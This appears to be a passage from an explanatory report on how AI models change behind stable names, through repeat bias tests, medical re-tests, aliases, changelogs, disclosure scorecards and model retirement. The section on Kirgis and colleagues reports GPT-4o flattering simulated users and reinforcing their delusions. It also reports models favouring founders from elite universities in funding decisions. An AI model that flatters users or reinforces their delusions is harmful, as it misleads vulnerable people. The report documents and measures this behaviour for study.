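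Hosts can differ in more than precision. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, reported in *K2 Vendor Verifier* that hosts of Kimi K2 differed significantly in tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to start a search or run a program. A developer tried to match Moonshot's results with vLLM, a popular program for running models. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the fix included an updated chat template, the pattern that arranges a conversation into the text a model receives. An outdated template can worsen results even if the host has copied every weight exactly.

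Moonshot now offers hosts early access to new models so that they can find such errors before customers do. It also plans to publish a leaderboard of hosts, according to its *Rebuilding the “Chain of Trust”*. Moonshot sells access to Kimi too, so it competes with the hosts it would rank.

### Two accurate opinions

Suppose two programmers tried Sonnet 4 in the last week of August 2025. The first sent 500 requests through Amazon Bedrock, and even at Bedrock's worst rate, about one of them would have gone to a wrong server. The second used Claude Code on August 31, and their requests started going to a wrong server early and kept going there all afternoon. The first would have told colleagues that Sonnet 4 was dependable, and the second that it could not be trusted with code, and both would have accurately described what they got.

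Two users who disagreed about Claude's quality might each reasonably have blamed the other's prompts. A colleague who averaged their opinions would have expected a mediocre model, which neither of them had used. To make sense of the disagreement, the colleague would have had to ask how each of them reached Claude and on which days. Even those answers would not have been enough if both used Claude Code, because chance decided which of them started on a wrong server.

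Public rankings combine such experiences from many users. The French government runs a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, warns that some of the hosts the site relies on may serve models at eight-bit precision or lower without saying so. A vote against a model may therefore reflect how one host runs it, but it counts against the model as a whole.

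## Fixed names tested again months later

Since Chen and colleagues compared differently named snapshots in 2023, several researchers have asked a model with the same name the same questions weeks or months apart. These tests better match the situation of someone relying on an old track record, because users can usually see only the name. If the answers differ, the provider may have changed something behind the name, but chance or a fault in the researchers' own software can also cause differences.

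### One snapshot, a year apart

Facchini ran the largest of these tests, with 248,400 requests over 13 months. A model acted as an investment fund. It read a pitch from a start-up with an AI language-learning tool, along with a short profile of the founder, and decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged all 216 resulting founders 25 times, so a single run took 5,400 requests.

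The first run took place on September 14, 2025, the second exactly a year later and the third in mid-October 2026. Of the four models in the first run, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name a year later. It received the same prompts both times.

Facchini measures each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual amounts vary. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In 2025, gpt-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about 17,000 euros more than other founders, a d of 0.47. A year later the difference was about 13,000 euros, a d of 0.37.

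| Effect on the amount invested (d) | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name, compared with White American | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name, compared with White American | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name, compared with White American | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
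| Roma name, compared with White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China, compared with the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain, compared with the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects gave a p-value of 0.005. If nothing had changed between the two Septembers, a difference this large would appear in about one in 200 comparisons. But no single effect passed the strictest test, not even the premium for French names, which had disappeared.

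The strictest test treats the 36 founder names, rather than the 5,400 answers, as the sample. Each name appears in 150 answers. If the model favors one French name for reasons unrelated to France, all 150 answers reflect that preference, and counting them separately overstates the evidence. The test also corrects for the higher chance of a fluke when checking nine effects. The fall in the elite premium had a p-value of 0.029 with answers as the sample, but 0.585 with names as the sample and the correction for nine tests.

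A joint test can still detect a change, because several modest shifts may add up to an unlikely pattern. Eight of the nine effects were smaller in September 2026 than a year before. These decreases are not independent evidence of a change, because all five origin effects use the same six White American names as their comparison group. If the model only became more generous to those names, all five effects would shift together. The joint test allows for this overlap, but its p-value seems to come from a standard formula that can give values that are too small with as few as 36 names.

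The October run helps show how much the results vary over a short period. Over those five weeks, the elite premium rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. The elite, French, Han Chinese and British-university effects changed at least four times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The female, Latinx and Kurdish effects changed by similar amounts over both periods, so ordinary variation could explain their changes over the year.

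The evidence that gpt-4.1's answers changed is therefore fairly good, but the cause is unknown. In 2025, the software did not record which model had answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that the first answers came from gpt-4.1 is the program's code, which requested that model by name. Facchini also hypothesized a change only after collecting both sets of answers. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and these changes can alter a model's output, so a routine change of this kind is a plausible cause. No document records such a change for gpt-4.1 in that period.

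### Large swings in five weeks

The same test on newer models shows the risk of comparing only two dates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 favored elite founders with a d of 0.71 in September 2026 and 0.88 in October. In euros, the premium nearly doubled, from about 37,000 to 71,000, and this change passed the strict test. But in the October run, the first five rounds of questions took 48 minutes and the other twenty took 18, and the amounts varied much more than in September. The researcher's settings were identical in both runs, so Anthropic may have served the model differently, but the data can't confirm that.

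The premium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol moved the other way, halving from 0.34 to 0.17. Facchini treats the model as unstable rather than changed, because its premium also varied within the September run, from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Over the five weeks, DeepSeek's and Mistral's models showed no change that remained statistically significant after correction.

These swings also weaken the comparison for gpt-4.1. Facchini repeated each run only once, so nobody knows how much each model's results usually vary between two days. The October run suggests that gpt-4.1 is steadier than Sol, but a second run in September 2025 would have been better evidence than one a year later.

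### The successors

For the models that had disappeared, Facchini tested the replacements the same companies offered in September 2026. Only the OpenAI pair was tested on the same day. In the other three pairs, the old and new models were tested a year apart, so the comparison can't separate the change of model from any changes in serving.

| Company | Old model → successor | Elite premium (d) | Elite premium (euros) |
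|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 → V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral | Large 2411 → Large 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

The two measures sometimes change in opposite directions, so comparing an old test score with a new one requires knowing which measure it uses. Mistral's successor gave elite founders a smaller bonus in euros, but its d was more than double the older model's. The older model's amounts had varied so widely (a standard deviation of 106,000 euros, against 39,000 for the successor) that its bonus was small by comparison. With OpenAI's pair, the bonus in euros nearly doubled while d fell slightly.

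Taken together, the nine effects differed between the old and new model in all four pairs. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant under the strictest correction. Its premium shifted largely from how much money founders got to whether they were funded at all. The old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about 30,000 euros extra. The new one funds them 33 points more often but gives those it funds only about 9,000 euros extra. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported that the bias had shrunk by two-thirds.

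The premium for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs, which covered five companies, old and new models, and the repeats in October, with d ranging from 0.17 to 0.88. In October, Facchini also tried six models on six different pitches, from logistics software to health technology, and found a statistically reliable premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't show whether the premium is unfair, since an investor might have reasons to favor a Harvard degree. A fund manager who learned in September 2025 that these models favor elite universities would still have been right a year later, but would have needed to measure again how large the premium was and at which point in the decision it arose.

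### An alias that followed ChatGPT

Kirgis and colleagues, who compared the ChatGPT website with the API, also encountered a change over time. In their 56 simulated conversations, the AI model Kimi K2 played the user. Two research assistants scored every reply for four harmful behaviors, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing and suggesting outside help. They gave each instance 1 to 3 points, depending on its strength.

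| Model and route | Harmful behavior per reply | Helpful behavior per reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 | 5.05 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 |

For delusion reinforcement and escalation, the gap between GPT-4o on the website and GPT-4o through the API was widest at the start of a conversation and had closed after about 15 turns. A shorter test would have made the website look safer relative to the API than it was for people who kept talking.

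Kirgis and colleagues compared their API conversations from early October 2025 with results from Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark that had tested the same models through the API in mid-August. The comparison covered only the 14 opening prompts that both used. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, helpful behavior clearly outweighed harmful behavior. GPT-4o scored about the same both times. The simulated user or the grading is therefore unlikely to have caused GPT-5's reversal, because both would have affected GPT-4o too.

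The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. An AI grader, a dated version of GPT-5, scored the conversations for this comparison. Its scores showed a gap in October about as large as the one in August, but in the opposite direction. The human graders scored only the October conversations and put helpful behavior ahead by a factor of about 2.6.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that behavior can change dramatically "despite the model, product, interface and version remaining the same." But the name they tested, gpt-5-chat-latest, is an alias. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in their appendix, it points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT, so the model behind the name was supposed to change whenever the chatbot did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about the alias.

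A known update also fits the dates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a new version of ChatGPT's default model, released on October 3, that was meant to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI compared it with the August 15 version on deliberately difficult conversations. The share of replies that did not break OpenAI's policies rose from 27 to 93 percent in conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 51 to 98 percent in those involving unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot. Kirgis and colleagues give no exact day for their October tests, so they may have started before the alias switched to the new version, but the update explains the direction and scale of what they saw.

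The same update made the model slightly worse at answering short factual questions. On a test of about 4,000 of them, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and the rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 percent, though differences that small may be partly chance. OpenAI published these figures on October 27, more than three weeks after the release, and had created its tests for delusions and attachment only after the August version was already in use. Someone who avoided GPT-5 for emotional conversations because of the August Spiral-Bench results would have had good reason at the time, but that opinion was outdated by late October.

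*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also objects that neither this study nor the one from 2023 states the smallest change it could reliably detect. With 14 conversations per model and route, Kirgis and colleagues were very unlikely to miss a complete reversal, but they could easily have missed a decline of 10 percent. Facchini, writing a month later, does give such a figure. When counted by answers, two runs of gpt-4.1 are usually enough to detect a change of 0.10 in the elite premium, and the observed change was exactly that size.

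### A GPT-4o snapshot with opposite results

The most dramatic claim about a fixed name concerns gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which Liu (2026) used as a judge in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. A DeepSeek model answered each task using one of eleven strategies, such as "solve step by step" or "use analogies," and GPT-4o compared the answer with one written in a standard way. The program raised the strategy's probability of being chosen again if its answer won and lowered it if the answer lost. After enough rounds, these probabilities reflected the judge's preferences.

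Liu tested whether habits learned on one kind of task carry over to another. The program trained one set of weights on visual tasks alone, and a second set first on text tasks and then on visual ones. The coupling coefficient is the distance between the two final sets divided by the length of the first. Zero means the sets are identical, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong coupling. In May 2026, eight runs gave values between 0.74 and 1.74, averaging 1.18. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that the only plausible explanation was a silent update to the model, and that such measurements have a shelf life of weeks.

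That conclusion doesn't hold up well. The program picks strategies at random, so two separately trained sets of weights should differ at least a little even if the judge has no preferences. Liu's baseline, with a judge that decided at random, produced clearly unequal weights. Eight coefficients of exactly zero in a row would be expected if the weights had never changed, for example because requests to the judge failed or the program couldn't read the replies. In another experiment in the same paper, GPT-4o scored exactly zero on both accuracy and how unequal the weights were, and Liu discarded that result as a data artifact.

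The effect returned on June 27, when the same snapshot produced strong coupling in all ten new runs, with averages around 1. If a silent update had caused the zeros, OpenAI would have had to undo it within weeks. The route to the model had also changed, from an intermediary called api2d for the May and June batches to a service called DMXAPI for the later runs. The paper describes these later runs in one passage as a replication over OpenAI's official API, but states in another that nobody attempted one. A fault at the intermediary, or a different model behind it, would explain the results just as well as an update by OpenAI.

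Liu reports a very large effect size and a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between May and June. These figures rule out chance, but they can't show whether the model changed or the connection broke, which raw replies could. Facchini kept the raw replies and found that 251 of more than 248,000 did not follow the required format. Facchini recovered the decision from all 251 and could report that none came from gpt-4.1's two September runs.

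### Medical questions asked again

Doctors have repeated their tests of chatbots more often than most professions, usually choosing models by the names that ordinary users see. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026), in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, gave ChatGPT 191 practice questions for the British medical licensing exam in June 2023 and again in December 2024, with "GPT-4" selected in the menu both times. With five answers to choose from, its score rose from 88.0 to 93.7 percent. Without the options, it rose from 68.1 to 81.7 percent. The biggest gain was on questions about managing a patient's condition, where its score without options rose from 51 to 74 percent.

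The paper gives a p-value of 1.00 for the larger of the two overall gains, which would mean no evidence of any change. That must be an error, because the number of correct answers rose from 130 to 156. Even if as many answers as possible had flipped in both directions, with 61 improving and 35 getting worse, the p-value would be about 0.01, so the evidence for the improvement is stronger than reported.

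Baskaran and colleagues acknowledge that the ChatGPT website offers no dated snapshots, so they can't tell whether the improvement came from retraining, other changes or chance. They asked each question only once. The exam papers were also freely available online and web browsing was switched on, so by December 2024 the model may have been trained on the questions or looked them up. GPT-4 may have become better at medicine, or only at this exam.

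*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 treatment scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Microsoft's Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. The companies had released new versions in between, only some of which reflected the 2023 guidelines. Some of the new answers were closer to medical guidelines and some were further away, so a doctor couldn't assume that an update had improved a chatbot's advice.

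Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) needed software to read 1,046 transcripts of follow-up calls in a Chinese heart study and decide, for example, whether a patient had been in hospital. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, they report that their adapted version of Qwen2-7B, a small open-weight model, was more stable over time than successive versions of GPT-4. The accuracy comparison is biased toward their model because they trained it for this task. Its stability is easier to accept, because a hospital that holds the weights decides when they change.

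### Steady averages and changing answers

Some repeat tests found no change. In *AI in respiratory care*, six chatbots, including ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 60 yes-or-no questions on lung disease every day for a week. Their totals ranged from 376 to 408 correct answers out of 420, and none showed a trend. But a week is short, and the daily test is small. A chatbot that averages 95 percent correct will score about 57 on a typical day and often 55 or 59 by chance, so an update that lowered its average score by two questions a day would not stand out.

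A steady average can hide many changed answers, as it did with GPT-3.5's medical score in 2023. *AI's ability to interpret unlabeled anatomy images and supplement educational research* tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice within a short time and found no significant change in accuracy for either. But ChatGPT's accuracy on individual items was considerably more consistent between the two rounds, scoring 0.77 to Claude's 0.51 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

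*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* shows the same thing with X-rays. Three models looked for fractures and repeated the task a month later.

| Model | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, a month later | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 83.0% | 77.8% | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.7% | 73.6% | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 54.9% | 13 | 19 |

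None of the three models changed significantly overall, because chance could explain the difference between the number of gains and losses. But Claude's verdict switched between right and wrong in 32 cases. Its accuracy rose by 8.6 points, while its F1 score, which combines the share of real fractures a model finds with the share of its reported fractures that are real, fell by 13 points. The kind of mistakes it made had changed, perhaps because it reported fractures less often. A user who had learned which errors to expect in the first month would have been checking for the wrong ones in the second.

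As a check within a much larger study of moral dilemmas, Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent 920 identically worded requests a second time to each of three models under the same names, at a temperature of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8 percent of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, did so only 85.6 percent of the time after three to fourteen days, so about 130 of its answers changed. But when Huang averaged the answers for each dilemma, Luna's overall position had moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

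Averages hid some changes here too. On one control dilemma, worded identically in both rounds, Luna's score on Huang's measure of how often it contradicts itself shifted by 0.17.

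## Version names, dated snapshots and changelogs

Kirgis and colleagues tested an alias, and Liu accessed GPT-4o through an intermediary, so they knew which name they had requested but not which model version produced the responses. Companies publish some of this information in menus, model names and dated changelogs.

### What a user or a developer can see

Chatbot users usually see only a model name in a menu. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models through Claude's website, running each prompt three to five times. The website shows no fixed version identifier, so they recorded the visible model name and the time. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed all their tests, but the next day Sonnet 4 failed a check for safe encoding on the same task. Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. The researchers suspected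 a silent change to Anthropic's infrastructure, but one failure in so few runs could also be chance, and the recorded name and time aren't enough to tell which.

Developers get more information, because an API can return the model's name along with the answer. Facchini stored this name for all of nearly 227,000 requests made in 2026, and it always matched the name requested. But the company supplies the name itself. As Abraham and Bucknall point out, no public mechanism lets a developer check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a dated name are the ones the company evaluated.

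### One name, ten models

DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) gives an unusually complete history of an alias. Developers requested the Chinese company's main chat model by the name deepseek-chat, and the log lists ten releases under that name over nineteen months.

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next | Main change that DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 | Follows instructions better (63.9 → 77.6 percent on one test) |
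| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 | Better at mathematics (55.0 → 71.0 percent) |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | 96 | Merged with a separate programming model |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 | Better at mathematics (74.8 → 82.8 percent on another test) |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | 88 | No details in the log |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 | Better at competition mathematics (39.6 → 59.4 percent) |
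| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | 32 | One model that answers with or without a thinking phase |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 | Mixes Chinese and English less often |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 | No details in the log |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | 144 | No details in the log |

A new model arrived about every nine weeks on average, but the gaps ranged from one week to five months. Someone who tested deepseek-chat on September 20, 2025, and published the results on September 30 would have tested V3.1 and recommended V3.2-Exp, two models later.

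DeepSeek gave each of these ten changes a version and a date, so none was a silent update. Old evidence therefore stays usable if it is dated. For example, a reader who finds a June 2025 review of deepseek-chat can look up that it describes V3-0324. The log doesn't help people who use deepseek-chat without knowing it, such as through a shop's customer-service assistant.

DeepSeek reported little about what got worse. It gave before-and-after scores for five of the ten releases, and every score rose, though a model with higher scores can still make new mistakes. The log also contains at least one slip. In January 2025, DeepSeek gave its new model R1 the name deepseek-reasoner, then wrote in the next sentence that developers could use that name to call V3.

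In April 2026, DeepSeek switched deepseek-chat to a new model again, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on July 24. The replacement names contain a version number, but DeepSeek changed the models behind them too. The name deepseek-v4-flash first referred to a preview. On July 31, DeepSeek replaced the preview in the API with a model of the same size that had new post-training, while the app and website kept their old models. On September 10, it temporarily routed the name to the next generation, V4.1-Flash. It moved the current name, deepseek-flash, to a newer version on October 17. By DeepSeek's figures, the score under that name on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 31.2 to 42.3.

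### A stable name that moved

Google recommends a stable model name for most finished products, and in July 2026 it gave gemini-3.5-flash as its example of one. On October 8, according to its developer changelog, Google was sending requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash, and requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It had released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use eight weeks earlier, at an introductory price promised until the end of December.

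Google announced the redirection and told developers to update their programs. If a developer missed the notice, the program kept running, but on a different model. When Google shuts a model down completely, as it did with Gemini 2.0 Flash in June, programs that still request it get errors, and Google's *Model versions* includes emergency advice for fixing them. An error is more disruptive than a redirection, but the developer can learn from it that the model is gone.

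Facchini had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash in September and classifies the redirection as product drift. For the October run, Facchini requested Gemini 3.8 Flash by name and kept the two sets of results separate. If the program had still requested the old name, it would have tested a different model in October while appearing to retest the September one.

Google also has two kinds of alias with different rules. On Google Cloud, its service for businesses, an auto-updated alias always points to the newest stable model. In the Gemini API, a "latest" name can also point to a preview or an experimental model. In January 2026, Google moved gemini-pro-latest and gemini-flash-latest to previews. According to the changelog, gemini-flash-latest moved again in May, to Gemini 3.5 Flash. By Google's rule, the alias should also have moved with later Flash releases, but the entries for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash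 don't mention it.

### What a snapshot keeps fixed

Providers promise more about snapshots than about aliases. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, the name a developer's program uses to call the model. An updated version gets a new ID.

Before the 4.6 generation, the name of a Claude snapshot ended in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest dated snapshot. Starting with that generation, short names such as claude-sonnet-4-6 are the snapshots themselves. Although the two short names look alike, only claude-sonnet-4-5 can switch to a different snapshot. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer names can too. Abraham and Bucknall describe the new scheme correctly in one passage but list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias in another.

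Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks the tokens. The company warns that updates to this infrastructure occasionally cause "minor differences" in behavior, and says these updates are the most likely cause when a previously stable ID behaves unexpectedly.

The differences are not always minor. Two of Anthropic's three faults in the summer of 2025, the misrouted requests and the compiler bug, occurred in the router and the sampling software. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026 can cause a different model, Opus 4.8, to answer instead. The promise covers neither case. An old test of a Claude snapshot is therefore good evidence about the weights, but weaker evidence about the service a customer gets today.

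Developers can test ChatGPT's newest model through OpenAI's API, but they can't pin it to a fixed version. OpenAI's documentation page *chat-latest* explains that snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version of the model", but the only name it lists is the alias chat-latest. Once the alias points to a newer model, researchers can't request the earlier one to repeat a test.

OpenAI updated chat-latest at least four times between June and November 2026. Its changelog lists the dates but not how the model's answers changed. In June, OpenAI described the alias as the Instant model then used in ChatGPT, but from August it described it as the latest model available to paying subscribers. Two tests of chat-latest run a few months apart may therefore have covered different kinds of model as well as different versions.

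An entry from September 25, 2026, is more useful. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It named the models and the kinds of work affected, and recommended that developers rerun their evaluations. OpenAI kept the same model names, so an image test published on September 24 may describe a fault that OpenAI fixed the next day.

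### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall compared such practices in their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scorecard has 29 questions on seven subjects, including version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosts on four further questions that apply only to hosts.

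One author scored the companies and linked every score to a quotation from a public document or an API response. The other author checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies independently, so borderline decisions depend on one person's judgment. Where all nine companies scored zero, the researchers searched for counterexamples, including in archived pages. They measured only what outsiders can see, so a company could keep careful internal records and still score badly.

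| Practice | Companies that follow it |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Documented snapshots that developers can select | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on changed behavior, not just on new models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Notes on changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Chatbot updates in the developer changelog | 1 of 7 |
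| Disclosure of the snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A public way to match an answer to the safety evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |

Abraham and Bucknall give two figures for notes on changed behavior, four of nine in their text and three of nine in the accompanying code. By either figure, most companies announce new models much more reliably than they describe changes to existing ones.

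The table's chatbot rows cover the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API. Only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog. Much of the evidence dates from the spring of 2026, and DeepSeek has since mentioned its app in changelog entries in August and October.

The total scores are less informative than the individual answers. OpenAI came first with 23 of 37 points, and Meta last with 8. Meta's API was partly closed to outsiders during the study, so the researchers couldn't check everything. Cohere, with 22 points, has a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI because the two chatbot questions don't apply to it. Six questions about retiring models are worth up to 12 points, while five about changelogs are worth up to 5. A company could therefore gain more by supporting its old models for longer than by documenting every change in behavior.

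Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria, but hosts with the same score can have different gaps. Only Together AI discloses the numerical precision of each model it hosts. It runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, for example, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. Hosts can also filter content differently. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so the same GPT-5 model might refuse a request on one service and answer it on the other.

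### From a safety evaluation to an answer

Suppose a hospital uses the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 and wants to know whether the safety scores that OpenAI published for GPT-5 apply to the answers it receives. In the system card, the document that reports the scores, OpenAI calls the tested systems gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. These names identify product lines, and OpenAI doesn't specify which snapshots it tested. The hospital can guess from the dates that its snapshot was one of them, but it can't confirm this.

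Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies publishes enough information for the hospital to complete that check. Seven publish numerical safety results, and six also compare the results of different versions, but they don't give outsiders a way to connect a test with a particular answer. Usage policies have a similar problem, since all nine companies apply them to the whole service rather than to a model version.

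Anthropic comes closest to reporting results for the exact model it releases. It states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has its own ID. For some dangerous capabilities, however, it reported the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate danger, but it means some figures don't describe the model customers use.

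### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Outsiders can test the models themselves, but by Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine companies have terms that restrict or might restrict benchmarking. Only Cohere explicitly prohibits it. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses about competing products that could also cover benchmarking.

These clauses haven't stopped academic testing in general. Facchini published results for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. But in July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and according to press reports, benchmarking was one of its concerns. Together AI, which discloses more about precision than the other hosts, also prohibits benchmarking.

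Only Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 have terms with neither kind of restriction, and none of them scored more than 15 points. The four companies with the highest disclosure scores all have terms that could discourage outsiders from checking what they disclose.

### Release notes for ordinary users

Companies also publish release notes for people who use chatbots without programming. In October 2026, OpenAI told ChatGPT users where to select GPT-6.1 Terra and that their overall usage limits would not change. It also said that some Plus and Pro subscribers might see Terra at Medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at Light effort in the default presets in Work. People who had never chosen a model could therefore get a different one, but OpenAI did not say which subscribers this would affect. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) give October 26 as the start of the release, but the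 model reached accounts gradually, so the date doesn't show when a particular person's model changed.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) cover the September 1 launch of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in two sentences. Anthropic called them the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work and referred readers to a blog post. An entry about Claude's memory from a week earlier was much more detailed. It explained where users can edit what Claude remembers, which subscriptions have memory on by default, and that topics such as health are left out unless the user chooses to include them.

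Google's October 13 entry on Gemini 4 Argon is also short, though it comes from the developer changelog and so isn't an exact counterpart. Google called Argon its most capable model for complex programming, mathematics and science, and linked to a guide on prices and technical changes. The entry didn't mention the Gemini app, so app users can't tell from it whether Argon now answers their questions.

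Release notes can also come late. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in the Extended setting, which subscribers choose when they want the model to reason for longer. The release notes did not mention the cut until February 4, 25 days later. Users who became less impressed with GPT-5.2 during that time had good reason to, but they could not have learned the cause from the notes.

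### Identifying a model by its contents

A content hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, so a company can't choose it freely as it can a name. The same calculation gives the same hash for identical files, while changing even one number in a file produces, for all practical purposes, a different hash. A hash therefore identifies the file's contents, not just its label.

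Replicate, which hosts models, identifies each version by a content hash, so a customer who records the hash during a test can request exactly that version months later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample. They argue that Replicate's system proves exact identification is technically possible, and that other companies simply don't offer it.

A hash of a model's files can show that a version hasn't changed, but not that it matches what the model's maker released. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared hosts' versions with Meta's original weights in 2024, one of those they flagged as different came from Replicate. The hash also doesn't cover the chips the model runs on or the batch size, and customers have to trust the host to run the files that the hash identifies.

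A company with secret weights could publish hashes too, because a hash doesn't reveal the contents of the file. Outsiders couldn't recalculate the hash, but an auditor with access to the company's servers could. If the company then replaced the weights under an old name, it would have to either publish a new hash or leave a false one in place.

### Why companies use aliases

Aliases are partly a convenience. Anthropic's *Models overview* offered them for development and testing, where a programmer may want the newest model without looking up its date. Anthropic usually moved its aliases within a week of a new snapshot and recommended specific versions for finished products. OpenAI gives similar advice about chat-latest. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-coder after merging its programming model into V2.5 so existing programs would still work.

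Aliases can also bring improvements to people who would never have switched versions. In OpenAI's tests, its October 2025 update to GPT-5 greatly improved replies to people who showed signs of delusion. A small company whose chatbot used the alias would have received that update automatically. If it had been able to pin the August version, it would have kept the old model's known behavior along with its worse replies to those users.

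Every old version a provider keeps available takes up chips. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, saying this would help it maintain enough capacity for existing work and new applications.

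## The retirement of familiar models

Providers eventually withdraw old models altogether. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, brought it back within days because so many people protested, and removed it again on February 13, 2026. The two removals produced an unusually large body of evidence about what users lose when a familiar model is withdrawn.

### How a provider withdraws a model

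A provider usually makes a newer model the default, moves the old one to a menu of "legacy" models, announces an end date and then removes it. Many companies call the announcement deprecation and the removal retirement, although OpenAI uses both words for the removal. The model often stays in the API longer, because developers have built programs around it.

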